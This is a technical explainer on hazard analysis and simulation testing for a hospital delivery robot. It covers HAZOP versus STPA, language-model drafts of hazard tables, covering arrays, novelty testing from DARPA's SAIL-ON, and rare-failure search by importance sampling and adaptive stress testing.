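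Heikkilä and colleagues made the comparison most relevant to the hospital robot. They studied autonomous machines that carry containers around a port, on roads shared with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The teams took a similar amount of time and found mostly similar scenarios, many of them about commands that came late or in the wrong order. This is unsurprising because HAZOP's guide words closely resemble STPA's four types of unsafe command. The teams also exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their results more alike.

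The researchers found that the methods encourage people to question different things. HAZOP looks for departures from the intended behaviour, so a team may take for granted that the intention is safe. For example, a HAZOP team might accept that the robot stops for a running resuscitation team, whereas an STPA team would ask where it stops. A good HAZOP leader could ask the same question, but would have to remember to.

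Everyone taking part in STPA needed to understand the method much better than in HAZOP, where an experienced leader can guide people who have never used it. This difference matters if the team includes a porter and a night nurse. Heikkilä and colleagues did not report how many scenarios each team found, so we can't tell from their study which method was more complete.

Together, these comparisons are reasonable evidence for using STPA where software gives many of the commands. But a team that uses only STPA could miss hazards, such as the eight that the collision-avoidance study found only with FMEA.

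### Drafts written by programs

A language model can now draft in minutes a table of hazards for people to review. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, trace serious attempts to automate HAZOP to the late 1980s, when researchers began writing rules that a computer could apply to a description of a plant. Experts judged only about 10 to 30% of the scenarios from one early system, HAZID, to be correct and useful. Developers of other systems reported much better results, and one estimated that its program halved the time a study took. Nobody had tested all the systems on the same plants.

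Those error rates don't apply to language models, which work very differently from a fixed set of rules. But the low figure for HAZID is a good reason not to judge a draft by its number of entries. Taylor and colleagues defined "discrimination" as the share of identified hazards that later proved significant, and put it at about 90% for their own analysis. A draft with low discrimination wastes reviewers' time and may tire them before they reach the significant hazards.

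A hospital could test how well a language model finds hazards in the hospital's robot by giving the model and a team of people the same description and having them list hazards separately. Suppose the people list 50 valid hazards. The model lists 60, of which engineers reject 20 as wrong or impossible. The people's list includes 30 of the remaining 40. The model has therefore found 60% of the hazards the people found and ten that they missed, but a third of its entries were invalid. The hospital should measure all three figures again when it changes to a newer model.

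The estimate of how many hazards both the analysts and the language model missed, about seven in this example, is even less reliable than usual. A language model learns from published writing, including accident reports and safety manuals that the analysts may also have studied, so both may overlook hazards that those texts leave out. Running the same model twice doesn't provide a second independent team. Close agreement between the two lists would show that the model is consistent, but both lists could still miss the same hazards.

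Local knowledge is another likely gap. Pasman and Rogers recount a warning from Trevor Kletz, an engineer involved in HAZOP's early development, that an automated study can miss a serious condition that is absent from the drawings but known to someone on the team. MacGregor, who promotes a method called Process Flow Failure Modes, gives examples in case studies. An analyst using this method works through the drawings before the meeting and writes down how each component could fail. In two studies of oil and gas facilities, the method produced 93 and 119 different causes, compared with 58 and 67 from earlier HAZOP meetings. But in one of the studies, the HAZOP team had found five causes that nobody could have identified from the drawings. They concerned the position of equipment, how often workers carried out a cleaning operation, and special maintenance problems. Similarly, a model given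 only the robot's specification could not learn that porters leave beds beside the east lift.

### Whether a draft narrows the search

Reviewers given a finished draft may also check whether each entry is right and forget to ask what is missing. HAZOP leaders worried about this long before language models. The leaders in MacGregor's studies made private notes on possible hazards but didn't enter causes in the worksheets beforehand, because they didn't want to lead the team or discourage people from contributing.

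Not all prepared material has this effect. Taylor and colleagues first analysed a larger plant that the company never built, then the distillation unit it did build. For the second analysis, they added a printed checklist of possible causes. On the parts common to both designs, the team recorded nine possible disturbances in the first analysis and 19 in the second. The checklist seemed to stimulate people's imagination, especially late in a long session. The team had also gained experience from the first analysis, which may explain part of the increase.

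A plausible explanation is that a general prompt such as "Valve remains open from the previous step" makes an engineer look for a valve, while a completed row that names the valve, the cause and the remedy leaves less to think about. Neither Taylor's nor MacGregor's work tests this explanation, but a team can easily guard against the problem by having people write their own lists before anyone opens the draft.

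The reviewers' lists can also be used to estimate how many hazards the draft missed. If the reviewers have read the draft first, a large overlap between their lists and the draft may mean only that they copied its ideas, and capture-recapture will make the analysis look nearly complete.

Fatigue may be a better reason to use a language model. In one of MacGregor's cases, the HAZOP team found 96% as many causes as the rival method in the first part of the plant, but only 20% as many in the last. Fatigue or lack of time could explain this, though the second case showed no decline. A language model could suggest more deviations for the last few functions on the list after the team has attempted them.

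### Choosing teams and methods

If the hospital can make only one improvement to its analysis, a second independent team is probably the best choice. The two teams should have different backgrounds. Two groups of navigation engineers would probably miss the same hazards, but a group led by a lift technician and a nurse might notice some of them. The teams should not share their lists until both have finished, and then somebody from neither team should match the entries. The unmatched hazards deserve the most attention because they show what kinds of hazard one team overlooked.

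The second team could examine only the three functions that bring the robot closest to patients, which would take 16.5 hours of HAZOP meetings instead of 38.5. If its list of hazards differs greatly from the first team's, the hospital has a good reason to pay for the rest of the analysis.

Using a different method for the second analysis should reduce shared blind spots, but it also makes the capture-recapture estimate harder to interpret. For the robot, one team could use HAZOP and the other STPA. Somebody should also go through the steps people carry out, such as loading medicines, clearing a fault and restarting the robot after a power cut, because the Danish team found so much by examining procedures. If nobody at the hospital is trained in STPA, a well-led HAZOP that questions the intended behaviour is likely to be more useful than an STPA study by people who don't understand its control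 diagram.

The language model's draft should come after the people's lists and before the final review. Reviewers can then examine the hazards only the model found, reject the errors, and ask whether the valid additions suggest a group of hazards they had neglected. The hospital should also set aside time to inspect the finished robot on the wards with the porters present, since about one in ten of the hazards in the Danish plant were discovered only after the plant was built.

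## Varying the values, combinations and rules of a scenario

A hazard analysis can describe a danger in one sentence, but a test needs exact conditions. "The robot stops across the door of a room where a patient needs resuscitation" doesn't specify how fast the resuscitation team is running or how far away it is. The robot may get out of the way in some versions and not in others, so developers turn each hazard into a set of related test scenarios.

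Testers can vary a scenario at three levels. They can change the values of listed factors, combine those values, or change the rules by which the surroundings work. Changing the rules can bring in some factors missing from the list, but only those that somebody can describe.

### From a sentence to a single test

Engineers who test automated vehicles distinguish three levels of scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter, so somebody can run it. For the robot in the doorway, the levels might be:

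| Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| A resuscitation team runs towards a patient's door | Speed: 1 to 5 metres per second | 3 metres per second |
| The team comes round a corner | Distance from the door: 5 to 30 metres | 9 metres |
| The robot is approaching the door from the other side | Distance from the door: 0 to 3 metres | 0.5 metres |
| The robot can back away | Reversing speed: 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second | 0.5 metres per second |
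| The corridor is dim | Light at floor level: 20 to 200 lux | 60 lux |
| The robot is carrying medicines | Load: 0 to 30 kilograms | 12 kilograms |

The designers required that the robot not stop within 1.5 metres of a patient's door. In the concrete test, the team reaches the door three seconds after coming into view. The robot needs two seconds to back away 1 metre, so it has one second to detect the team, stop and start reversing. If the team runs at 4.5 metres per second, it arrives after two seconds and the robot has no time to react. The sentence in the hazard analysis covers both cases.

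ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers*, part of the documentation for a language for describing driving scenarios, sets out the steps from a finding to a test. Engineers begin with a "stub", which covers only the moment before the supposed hazard. In ASAM's example, a car overtakes, merges a short distance ahead and brakes hard. They then remove any detail that restricts the scenario unnecessarily, for instance by asking whether a truck or a motorcycle could have the same effect. They add a context, such as a highway in poor visibility, and a condition that the simulator can monitor, such as a gap of less than 1 metre at more than 10 km/h. Finally, they write the logical scenario, find out which parameters affect the result, and choose values for the concrete tests.

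Removing details is probably the step most likely to reveal something new. The robot's designers might realise that the hazard can arise without a resuscitation team. A nurse hurrying to a patient who has fallen out of bed would need to get through the doorway just as urgently, but with no trolley or alarm to signal the emergency.

### Choosing the ranges

Some ranges come from the operational design domain. The robot is designed for at least 50 lux at floor level, but the range in the table starts at 20 because a team also needs to know what the robot does outside its domain. Other ranges come from measurement. The hospital could time the resuscitation team during drills, but if all the drills are on weekday mornings, it may never record how fast people run when the corridor is empty at night.

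A continuous range contains too many values to test, so engineers often divide it into equivalence classes. In ASAM's example, visibility of up to 50 metres is one class and 50 to 150 metres is the next. The team tests one value from each class and assumes that the system would behave the same way at every other value in that class. That assumption can easily be wrong. A class called "running", from 2.5 to 5 metres per second, would contain both versions of the doorway test, and a team that tried only 3 metres per second could conclude that the robot copes with running people.

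Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, report that values drawn at random from the whole range worked better than classes defined by experts. They tested adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and planted one fault in each of 62 copies of the system. Random values improved fault detection in sets of seven scenarios, but the typical results were similar in sets of 80. A team that can run only a few tests therefore has the most to gain from random values. It should still test the ends of each range and any limit in the design, since a random draw could easily miss them.

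Developers can find out which parameters matter by changing one at a time. This saves a lot of work, but it can mislead them. For example, a robot's load may have no effect on its stopping distance on a dry floor but lengthen it considerably on a wet one.

### Covering combinations without testing them all

At one test a second, a simulator would need 110 years to try every combination of the robot's 20 three-valued factors. A covering array is a much shorter table of tests. Each row is a test, each column is a factor, and the tests together include every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, or whatever number the team chooses. The following array covers every pair of values for three factors:

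| Test | Floor | Load | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Empty | Clear |
| 2 | Dry | Full | Bed coming out |
| 3 | Wet | Empty | Bed coming out |
| 4 | Wet | Full | Clear |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. But no test combines a wet floor, a full load and a bed coming out of the lift, so if the robot fails only when all three occur, the team won't discover the failure. To cover every combination of the three, the team would need to run all eight possible tests, so the array wouldn't reduce the number.

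The savings appear when there are more factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the University of Texas, gives an array of tests for ten factors with two values each. Its 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three factors, while testing every possible case would take 1,024. So few tests are enough because each one covers many combinations at once. There are 120 ways to choose three factors from ten, and each choice has eight possible settings, which makes 960 combinations. Each test covers 120 of them, so at least eight tests would be needed even if they never overlapped, and some overlap is unavoidable.

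For *n* factors with *v* values each, the number of tests needed to cover combinations of *t* factors grows roughly in proportion to *v*^*t* × log *n*. It therefore rises much faster with the size of the combinations than with the number of factors. With 20 factors of five values each, one of NIST's programs covers every combination of three factors in 444 tests and every combination of four in 3,019. With 30 factors, covering every combination of four takes 3,749 tests, an increase of 24%.

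The robot's 20 three-valued factors would need no more than those 444 tests, because fewer values mean fewer combinations. The simulator could run them in under eight minutes. Staging them in a real corridor at ten minutes each would take 74 hours, which is still possible.

Random tests also cover many combinations, but covering the last few takes many more tests. For ten factors with four values each, Kuhn and his co-authors needed 151 tests to cover every combination of values for any three factors, and estimated that random generation would need about 914. But complete coverage doesn't necessarily find more faults. Birkemeyer and Schaefer's description of highway scenarios for cruise control had 197 elements, which could form about 152 trillion scenarios. Sets of 80 scenarios that covered every pair of elements detected about as many planted faults as random sets of the same size. The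 random sets' results varied more, so a team that could run only one set would take a greater risk with a random one.

Somebody also has to decide the correct result of each test. For the doorway, the designers can use their requirement. It is harder to say what the robot should do with a full load on a wet floor when a bed comes out of the lift and the remote operator isn't answering. If nobody can say, the team has found a gap in the specification before running the test.

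### How many factors real failures involve

Covering arrays are useful only if most failures depend on a few factors. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing each setting separately might never have produced the failure, but testing every pair would have.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, looked for this pattern in several collections of failures. In 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data, 67% of the failures needed only one factor to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. Among recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four factors. Some failures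 in an early web browser and a web server involved as many as six factors, although some of the reports were so unclear that the true number may have been lower.

Testing pairs was less effective on other systems. It revealed more than 80% of some kinds of bug in the software that autonomously planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and its interfaces. It also found 53% of the faults that researchers had planted in a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Finding all of those faults required testing combinations of five factors.

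NIST calls this pattern the "interaction rule". Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", while noting that this can't guarantee finding every defect. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because only 109 of the 342 device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions involved. Engineers probably find it easier to explain a failure with one cause than one with seven, so the discarded recalls may have included more of the complicated failures.

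Kuhn and colleagues also warned in 2004 that the approach might work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. This is a serious limitation for the robot, because "wet floor, full load, bed" is one row in an array, but the outcome may depend on whether the bed appears before or after the robot starts to brake. The team can add a factor for the order, with values such as "bed first" and "braking first", but only if somebody realises that the order could matter.

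### Why learned systems may be different

NIST's data come from ordinary programs, in which programmers wrote the conditions that determine what the program does next. Interactions between factors affect the path a program takes through its code (NIST, 2019). The medical device could fail on two factors because its code had a branch for that pair of conditions. Programmers rarely write a condition that depends on ten things at once, so few failures require a combination of ten factors.

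A neural network doesn't have branches of this kind. It performs the same calculations on every image, using numerical weights learned from data. Every pixel can affect the result, so there is no obvious reason why a failure should depend on only two or three properties of the scene. Kuhn's course slides, *Assured Autonomy* (2021), list as an open research question whether failures of autonomous systems also involve only one to six factors. The review *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) criticises a method that covers only pairs, on the grounds that inputs in real systems typically interact in much larger groups.

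In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) studied programs that classify images or text, and disturbed the inputs in several ways at once. For example, they might blur, brighten and enlarge an image, each to one of several degrees. If the disturbances acted independently, their effects would multiply. A program that was right 90% of the time with the first, 80% with the second and 70% with the third would be right about 50% of the time with all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). But disturbances often don't act independently. A program that finds lane markings might cope with fog or motion blur alone but fail when both are present.

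Arif and her colleagues therefore ran only the tests with one or two disturbances, and trained a second program on the results to predict the outcomes of tests with three or four. For three disturbances at six levels each (counting "none" as a level), this means running 90 tests and predicting the results of another 125. On five classification tasks, the predicted average accuracy was within 7% of the true average, and the method reduced computation by 60 to 80%.

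So small combinations can reveal much about larger ones, even in learned systems. But the 7% is an error in an average over many tests, and an average can hide one disastrous combination. The robot's camera could recognise people in 95% of tests overall and still miss nearly every patient in a white gown when the light is dim and the floor is wet and reflective. For any function that relies on a neural network, it would be prudent to cover combinations of at least three or four factors, and not to call the result exhaustive.

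Counting combinations can also help when a learned system is used in a new place. Kuhn describes a program that looked for aircraft in 21,151 satellite images from southern California and 10,849 from northern California. A model trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, but a model trained on the smaller northern set did equally well on both sets. Researchers described each image by 12 features and compared the pairs of values in the two sets. About 12% of the northern pairs were missing from the southern set, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set.

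This is one example, and Kuhn says that much more work is needed to establish the link with accuracy. Still, it suggests an easy check before the robot starts work in a second hospital. The manufacturer could list the combinations of floor, lighting and traffic that occur there and count how many were missing from the robot's tests.

### Changing the rules

A covering array can vary only the factors in its columns. Its tests might include a lift that is slow, full or out of order, but the lift works by the same rules in every test. A team can look for a different kind of surprise by changing those rules.

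DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on this problem from 2019 to 2023. It was called SAIL-ON, short for Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe its classification of novelties and illustrate it with chess:

| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
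| Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Others who pursue goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | What other agents do | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How behaviour affects several things | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
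| Environment | Conditions that don't depend on a particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What other agents want | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Changes that nobody directly chooses | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The programme called this list a "novelty hierarchy", but the later types aren't necessarily harder than the earlier ones. The boundaries between types aren't always clear either. For example, a longer board changes both an object and the distance between the two armies.

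### Novelty as a transformation

To generate such changes systematically, researchers need a more exact description of what is changing. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) represents an environment as *E* and a change as a function that turns *E* into a new environment, *E*′. Its environments are grid worlds in which an agent collects materials and makes things. A function can alter the layout, the objects, the recipes for turning one thing into another, the available actions, or the cost or effects of an action. Researchers can build complicated changes from simple ones by applying one function to the output of another.

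*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) gives a fuller treatment that covers all eight types. It divides an environment into rules and a scenario generator. The rules determine what kinds of thing exist, what each agent can do, and what happens without anyone choosing it. The scenario generator produces starting situations and specifies how to measure performance. R-transformations change the rules, and T-transformations change the generator.

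Suppose the rules allow the robot to go through a ward door whenever it is open. An R-transformation could add the condition that a staff member must also have shown a badge. A T-transformation could keep the rules the same but start each delivery with twice as many beds in the corridor. It could also change the measure of success from the number of deliveries to the longest time any patient waits.

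Researchers disagree about whether a change is novel in itself. Molineaux and his co-authors define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what the agent has experienced, so that they can test different agents on the same change. For Goel and colleagues, something is novel only to an agent that hasn't met it and can't work it out from what it knows. A robot that navigates by a stored map would find a mirror-image building novel, while one that relied on its scanner might not. A novel change may also be irrelevant to an agent, as a change in the height of a lamp is to a robot vacuum cleaner. Test designers can use both definitions, the first to specify the change and the second to ask which of the robot's assumptions it breaks.

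### Four changed rules for the robot

Four of the eight types might lead to these tests:

| Type | Changed rule | Assumption it breaks | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | Two wards swap floors over a weekend | A ward stays at its place on the map | Does the robot hand medicines to the wrong ward? |
| Interactions | When the robot calls the lift, the controller cancels everyone else's call | The robot's calls affect only the robot | How long does a porter with an urgent bed wait? |
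| Goals | During an outbreak, guards try to stop anything leaving the ward | People want the robot to get past | Does it call the operator, or keep trying to drive round the guard? |
| Events | After 10 p.m., a fire door closes if nobody has used it for ten minutes | The way in is also the way out | Can the robot get stuck between two doors with insulin on board? |

None of these tests needs a faulty robot or unusual objects. A search through values and combinations of corridor width, light and load wouldn't produce any of them, because every combination would leave the lift controller and the guards behaving as usual. The team can also try some of the changes without a simulator, for example by having a colleague play the guard.

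In the formal version, the fire door's rule needs a clock, a timer that restarts whenever somebody goes through, and an event that closes the door when both conditions hold. Molineaux and his co-authors classify such a change as an event novelty if at least one trigger is outside every agent's control (the time of night) and at least one depends on what agents do (using the door). A program can check whether a rule meets this definition, so it can also generate rules of a chosen type.

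*Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) uses a program to suggest novelties because people who invent them tend to fixate on one kind, such as strange new objects. A developer first writes a formal description of the environment. The program then produces about 100 candidate changes, and the developer picks a promising one, builds it into the simulator and tests it on an ordinary agent. Each novelty took two to four hours, not counting the time spent writing the description.

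Some of the resulting rules were odd but effective. In the board game Monopoly, one rule let owners collect rent only while they were in jail. In VizDoom, a shooting game, the ordinary agent had won 991 of 1,000 games, but it won none when the game turned it a further 15 degrees to the left after every rotation. A robot with one worn wheel might drift similarly. The developers were looking for changes that would affect performance, so the results don't indicate how much damage a typical rule change would do, but they do show that a small change can defeat a system with an almost perfect record.

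### How SAIL-ON tested its agents

In earlier research, the people who designed an agent often also designed its tests, so the "unexpected" changes were ones they had already thought of. DARPA instead chose ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, and kept the evaluators' novelties secret from the designers. It also required each agent to work in several domains, so that designers couldn't tailor an agent to one game. By the end, every agent had to deal with all eight types of novelty in three domains plus a military one.

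Each trial was a series of games or other tasks. The first ones were normal. Then, at a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced a novelty that applied to the rest. A baseline agent with no means of adapting went through the same series for comparison.

Evaluators scored detection and performance separately. For detection, they counted the trials in which the agent reported a novelty only after it had appeared, how long it took to do so, and how often it raised a false alarm. For performance, they used two ratios:

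reaction performance = new agent's score after the change / baseline's score before the change

task improvement = new agent's score after the change / (new agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose an older version of the robot, the baseline, delivers 90% of its medicines on time. After the fire doors start closing, it delivers 36% on time, while the new version delivers 72%. The new version's reaction performance is 72 / 90 = 0.8, meaning its on-time rate is four-fifths of the baseline's rate before the doors started closing. Its task improvement is 72 / (72 + 36), or about 0.67, where 0.5 would mean that both versions did equally well.

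The evaluators also calculated reaction performance for the first 10% of tasks after the change, and task improvement for both the first and the last 10%. The early tasks matter most for a hospital, because a robot that needs 20 attempts to learn about a new hazard may injure somebody before it adapts, whereas losing 20 games of Monopoly does little harm. Even a robot with a good early score could make one dangerous delivery among many successful ones, so the hospital would have to count hazardous behaviour separately.

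### What the programme learned

The most useful lesson for the robot is that an agent's performance after a novelty did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the novelty. Some agents did well because their methods didn't rely on the details that had changed. Similarly, a robot that always keeps patients' doorways clear will do so for a resuscitation team, a fire crew or a runaway trolley, whether or not it detects anything unusual. This is encouraging because detectors often miss unfamiliar things. It suggests that developers should put some of their effort into behaviour that stays safe under many rules, rather than all of it into detecting novelty.

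Several teams also developed ways for an agent to describe a novelty, for example as a new object or a new interaction. According to Holder and colleagues, these descriptions didn't significantly improve the agents' ability to adapt. A description could still help the remote operator understand why the robot has stopped, but the programme's performance scores wouldn't measure that benefit.

These lessons warrant some caution. Holder and his co-authors present them as general conclusions, without figures. Most of the domains were games, including Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft and VizDoom, and another was the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. Games have clear scores, and an agent can start again after a disaster. The programme also ended in 2023, before today's language-model agents came into use.

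Secrecy also made the results hard for outside reviewers to verify, and it hid only the individual novelties. The designers knew that novelties would come and eventually learned what types to expect. The evaluators could test only changes that they or their generators had produced. The programme also did not find a clear way to measure in advance how difficult a task would be. If the robot copes with 40 invented changes, nobody can say how hard those were compared with the changes it will meet in the hospital.

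### Changes that the description can't express

None of the three approaches can vary a factor that the written description omits, such as a magnetic field. ASAM likewise says that covering the whole design domain for driving is like covering an empty space, because categories such as road type and weather don't include the bridges, obstacles and other road users that a scenario also needs.

Rule changes have the same limit, even when a program generates them. The Monopoly rule about collecting rent in jail was a surprising combination, but rent, owners and jail were already in the game. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in their own language, which can't express what an agent is able to observe. A generator that uses this language will therefore never produce an event such as a robot losing its satellite positioning. In the hospital robot's scenario, the generator could close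 a fire door, but it couldn't make the robot's scanner stop detecting things.

Teams can find some of these gaps by comparing the simulator's parameters with the six layers of the surroundings and with the list of assumptions. For example, the robot's list included "The sensors can detect anything in the corridor". If no parameter in the simulator can make this false, the team should add one, or record that the simulation doesn't test the assumption and test it another way. They could start by smearing hand gel on the real scanner in an empty corridor. The comparison won't help with an assumption that is also missing from the list. Automated search can try millions of variations to find the ones that lead to failure, but it has the same limit because it searches only the space that the description defines.

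## Searching simulations for rare failures

Even the space of scenarios that developers have described is usually far too large to simulate in full. The robot's doorway scenario has six parameters, and people, beds and lifts can behave differently at every moment of a run. A search program has to pick a tiny fraction of the possible runs, and the best choice depends on whether the team wants to know how often the robot fails, which failure is most likely, or how many different ways it can fail.

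### How many random runs are needed

The simplest method is to draw runs at random, with each condition occurring as often as it does in the hospital, and count the failures. If *n* runs produce *k* failures, the estimated failure probability is *k*/*n*. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) calls this method inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare.

A short calculation shows how inefficient. Let *p* be the true probability that a run fails. If each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0, a single run has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and its standard deviation is the square root of that. Dividing by *p* gives the typical error as a share of the true value:

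relative error = √((1 − *p*) / (*n* × *p*))

For a relative error of 10%, set the left side to 0.1 and solve for *n*:

*n* = (1 − *p*) / (0.1² × *p*) ≈ 100 / *p*

If one run in a million fails, the team needs about 100 million runs to estimate the failure rate to within about 10%. That many runs would produce about 100 failures. Chance typically moves a count of 100 up or down by about ten, so about one estimate in three would still be wrong by more than 10%. At one run a second, the runs would take just over three years, and the team would have to repeat them after every change to the software.

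### Making dangerous conditions more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting for the exaggeration. Each failure counts for less than 1 if the search made it more likely, and for more than 1 if the search made it less likely:

estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all failed runs, of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

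Here *x* is everything that happened in the run, *P*(*x*) is its probability in normal operation, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the search. The ratio is the run's weight.

Suppose a resuscitation team runs towards the robot in one in 1,000 deliveries, and the robot blocks the doorway in one in 1,000 of those encounters. The true probability of failure is one in a million per delivery. The developers simulate 100,000 deliveries and include a running team in half of them.

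| | Normal probability | Probability in the search | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team is running | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| No team is running | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 |

The 50,000 runs with a team produce about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 100,000, or one in a million. Without the weights, the developers would report one failure in 2,000 runs. Random sampling would probably have found no failures in 100,000 runs. To reach a 10% relative error, the developers need about 200,000 runs, compared with 100 million under random sampling.

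If the robot fails once when no team is running, the weight on that run adds 1.998 / 100,000 to the estimate, raising it from one in a million to 21 in a million. The increase may be a real warning, but it rests on a single run. If the developers had included a team in every run, they could never have found this failure, and they could not have told from their figures that it was missing. The estimate is sound only if the search has some chance of producing every failure that can occur in normal operation.

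For this reason, DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from a company that certifies ships and other equipment, recommends drawing some runs from the high-risk region and the rest from normal operation. If half the runs come from normal operation, no run's weight can exceed 2.

The developers still have to find the high-risk region. DNV describes fitting a statistical model to the results so far and choosing the next test near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. For example, if the robot clears the doorway when the team runs at 3 metres per second but not at 4.5, the developers will learn more from a test at 3.75 than from one at 1. The statistical model applies this idea to several parameters at once.

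Long scenarios are harder because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step, so the variance of the estimate grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps halves or doubles the weight, the final weight can range from about a millionth to about a million, and a few runs with huge weights will dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give this growth in variance as the reason most tests of self-driving cars that used importance sampling covered only simple scenarios.

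Liu and Feng also describe an alternative called importance splitting. The simulator copies runs that pass an intermediate threshold, such as the robot entering a doorway while people are running, and drops the others. If one run in 100 passes the first threshold, and one in 100 of the copied runs passes each of the next two, the team estimates three probabilities of 1% instead of one probability of one in a million. The difficulty is choosing thresholds that lead towards failure.

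### The most likely path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. A search that ignores probability will return many crashes that developers can do little about, because another driver can make almost any car crash by swerving into it at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore combined the search for failure with a model of how likely each event is.

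A learning program plays the part of an opponent. It controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as the wind or the movements of other people, but not the system under test. At each step it chooses a disturbance, and it receives points as follows:

- During the run, it receives the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
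- If the run ends without a failure, it loses points according to how far the system was from failing.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that end in failure, the most probable one scores highest. Suppose the robot blocks a doorway if a visitor stops, a trolley rolls and the lift closes early, each with a probability of one in ten. That sequence has a probability of one in 1,000, so it scores higher than a single event with a probability of one in 10,000. The penalty for missing lets the program learn from near misses long before it causes a failure.

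Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and mostly explores the promising branches while still trying less explored ones. At each step, the search sets the starting number of the simulator's random number generator. It can return to an earlier situation by repeating the same numbers, so it doesn't need to read the system's internal state.

This mattered for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied the prototype only as compiled software. Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a comparison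 on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time.

Those percentages aren't failure rates, because the searches began from situations likely to end in a near collision and the program then made them worse. An unsuccessful search also doesn't show that an encounter is safe, because the program may have missed a failure.

In one kind of failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. In another, three aircraft all received conflicting messages from one another, and the system instructed them all to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about this second problem, so rediscovering it revealed nothing new, but it was good evidence that the search could find real faults.

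Other failures were less useful. In some, the pilot did the opposite of the instruction for several seconds before obeying it. In others, an aircraft suddenly accelerated towards its neighbour. Lee and colleagues considered these rarer than their model implied, partly because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive. The "most likely" failure is therefore the most likely only under the probabilities assumed in the simulator.

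The method can also be used to compare two versions of a system, by searching for encounters in which one fails and the other doesn't. Starting from 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, succeeded, and 39 on which the reverse happened. The hospital robot's developers could use this search before each update to look for situations the old software handled and the new software doesn't.

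### Training traffic to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined learned opponents with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated cars to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move at selected moments with a learned probability. Because the simulator recorded that probability, they could weight each crash to estimate the natural crash rate.

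Training such traffic is difficult because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. "Dense" learning discards those moments. In one training task, Feng and colleagues removed 99.3% of the time steps.

They then estimated the crash rate of a simulated self-driving car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. They accepted an error of 30% at 90% confidence, which takes about 30/*p* random runs, where *p* is the crash rate. The natural crash rate was 1.58 in ten million, so ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs. The trained traffic reduced this to an average of 91,000. The car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 runs with the trained traffic, so without the weights, the estimate would be about 20,000 times too high.

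Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer surrounded it with simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million. But they varied mainly road layout and the movement of other vehicles, which are two of the six layers of a driving environment, so their crash rate can't include crashes caused by snow or a dirty sensor.

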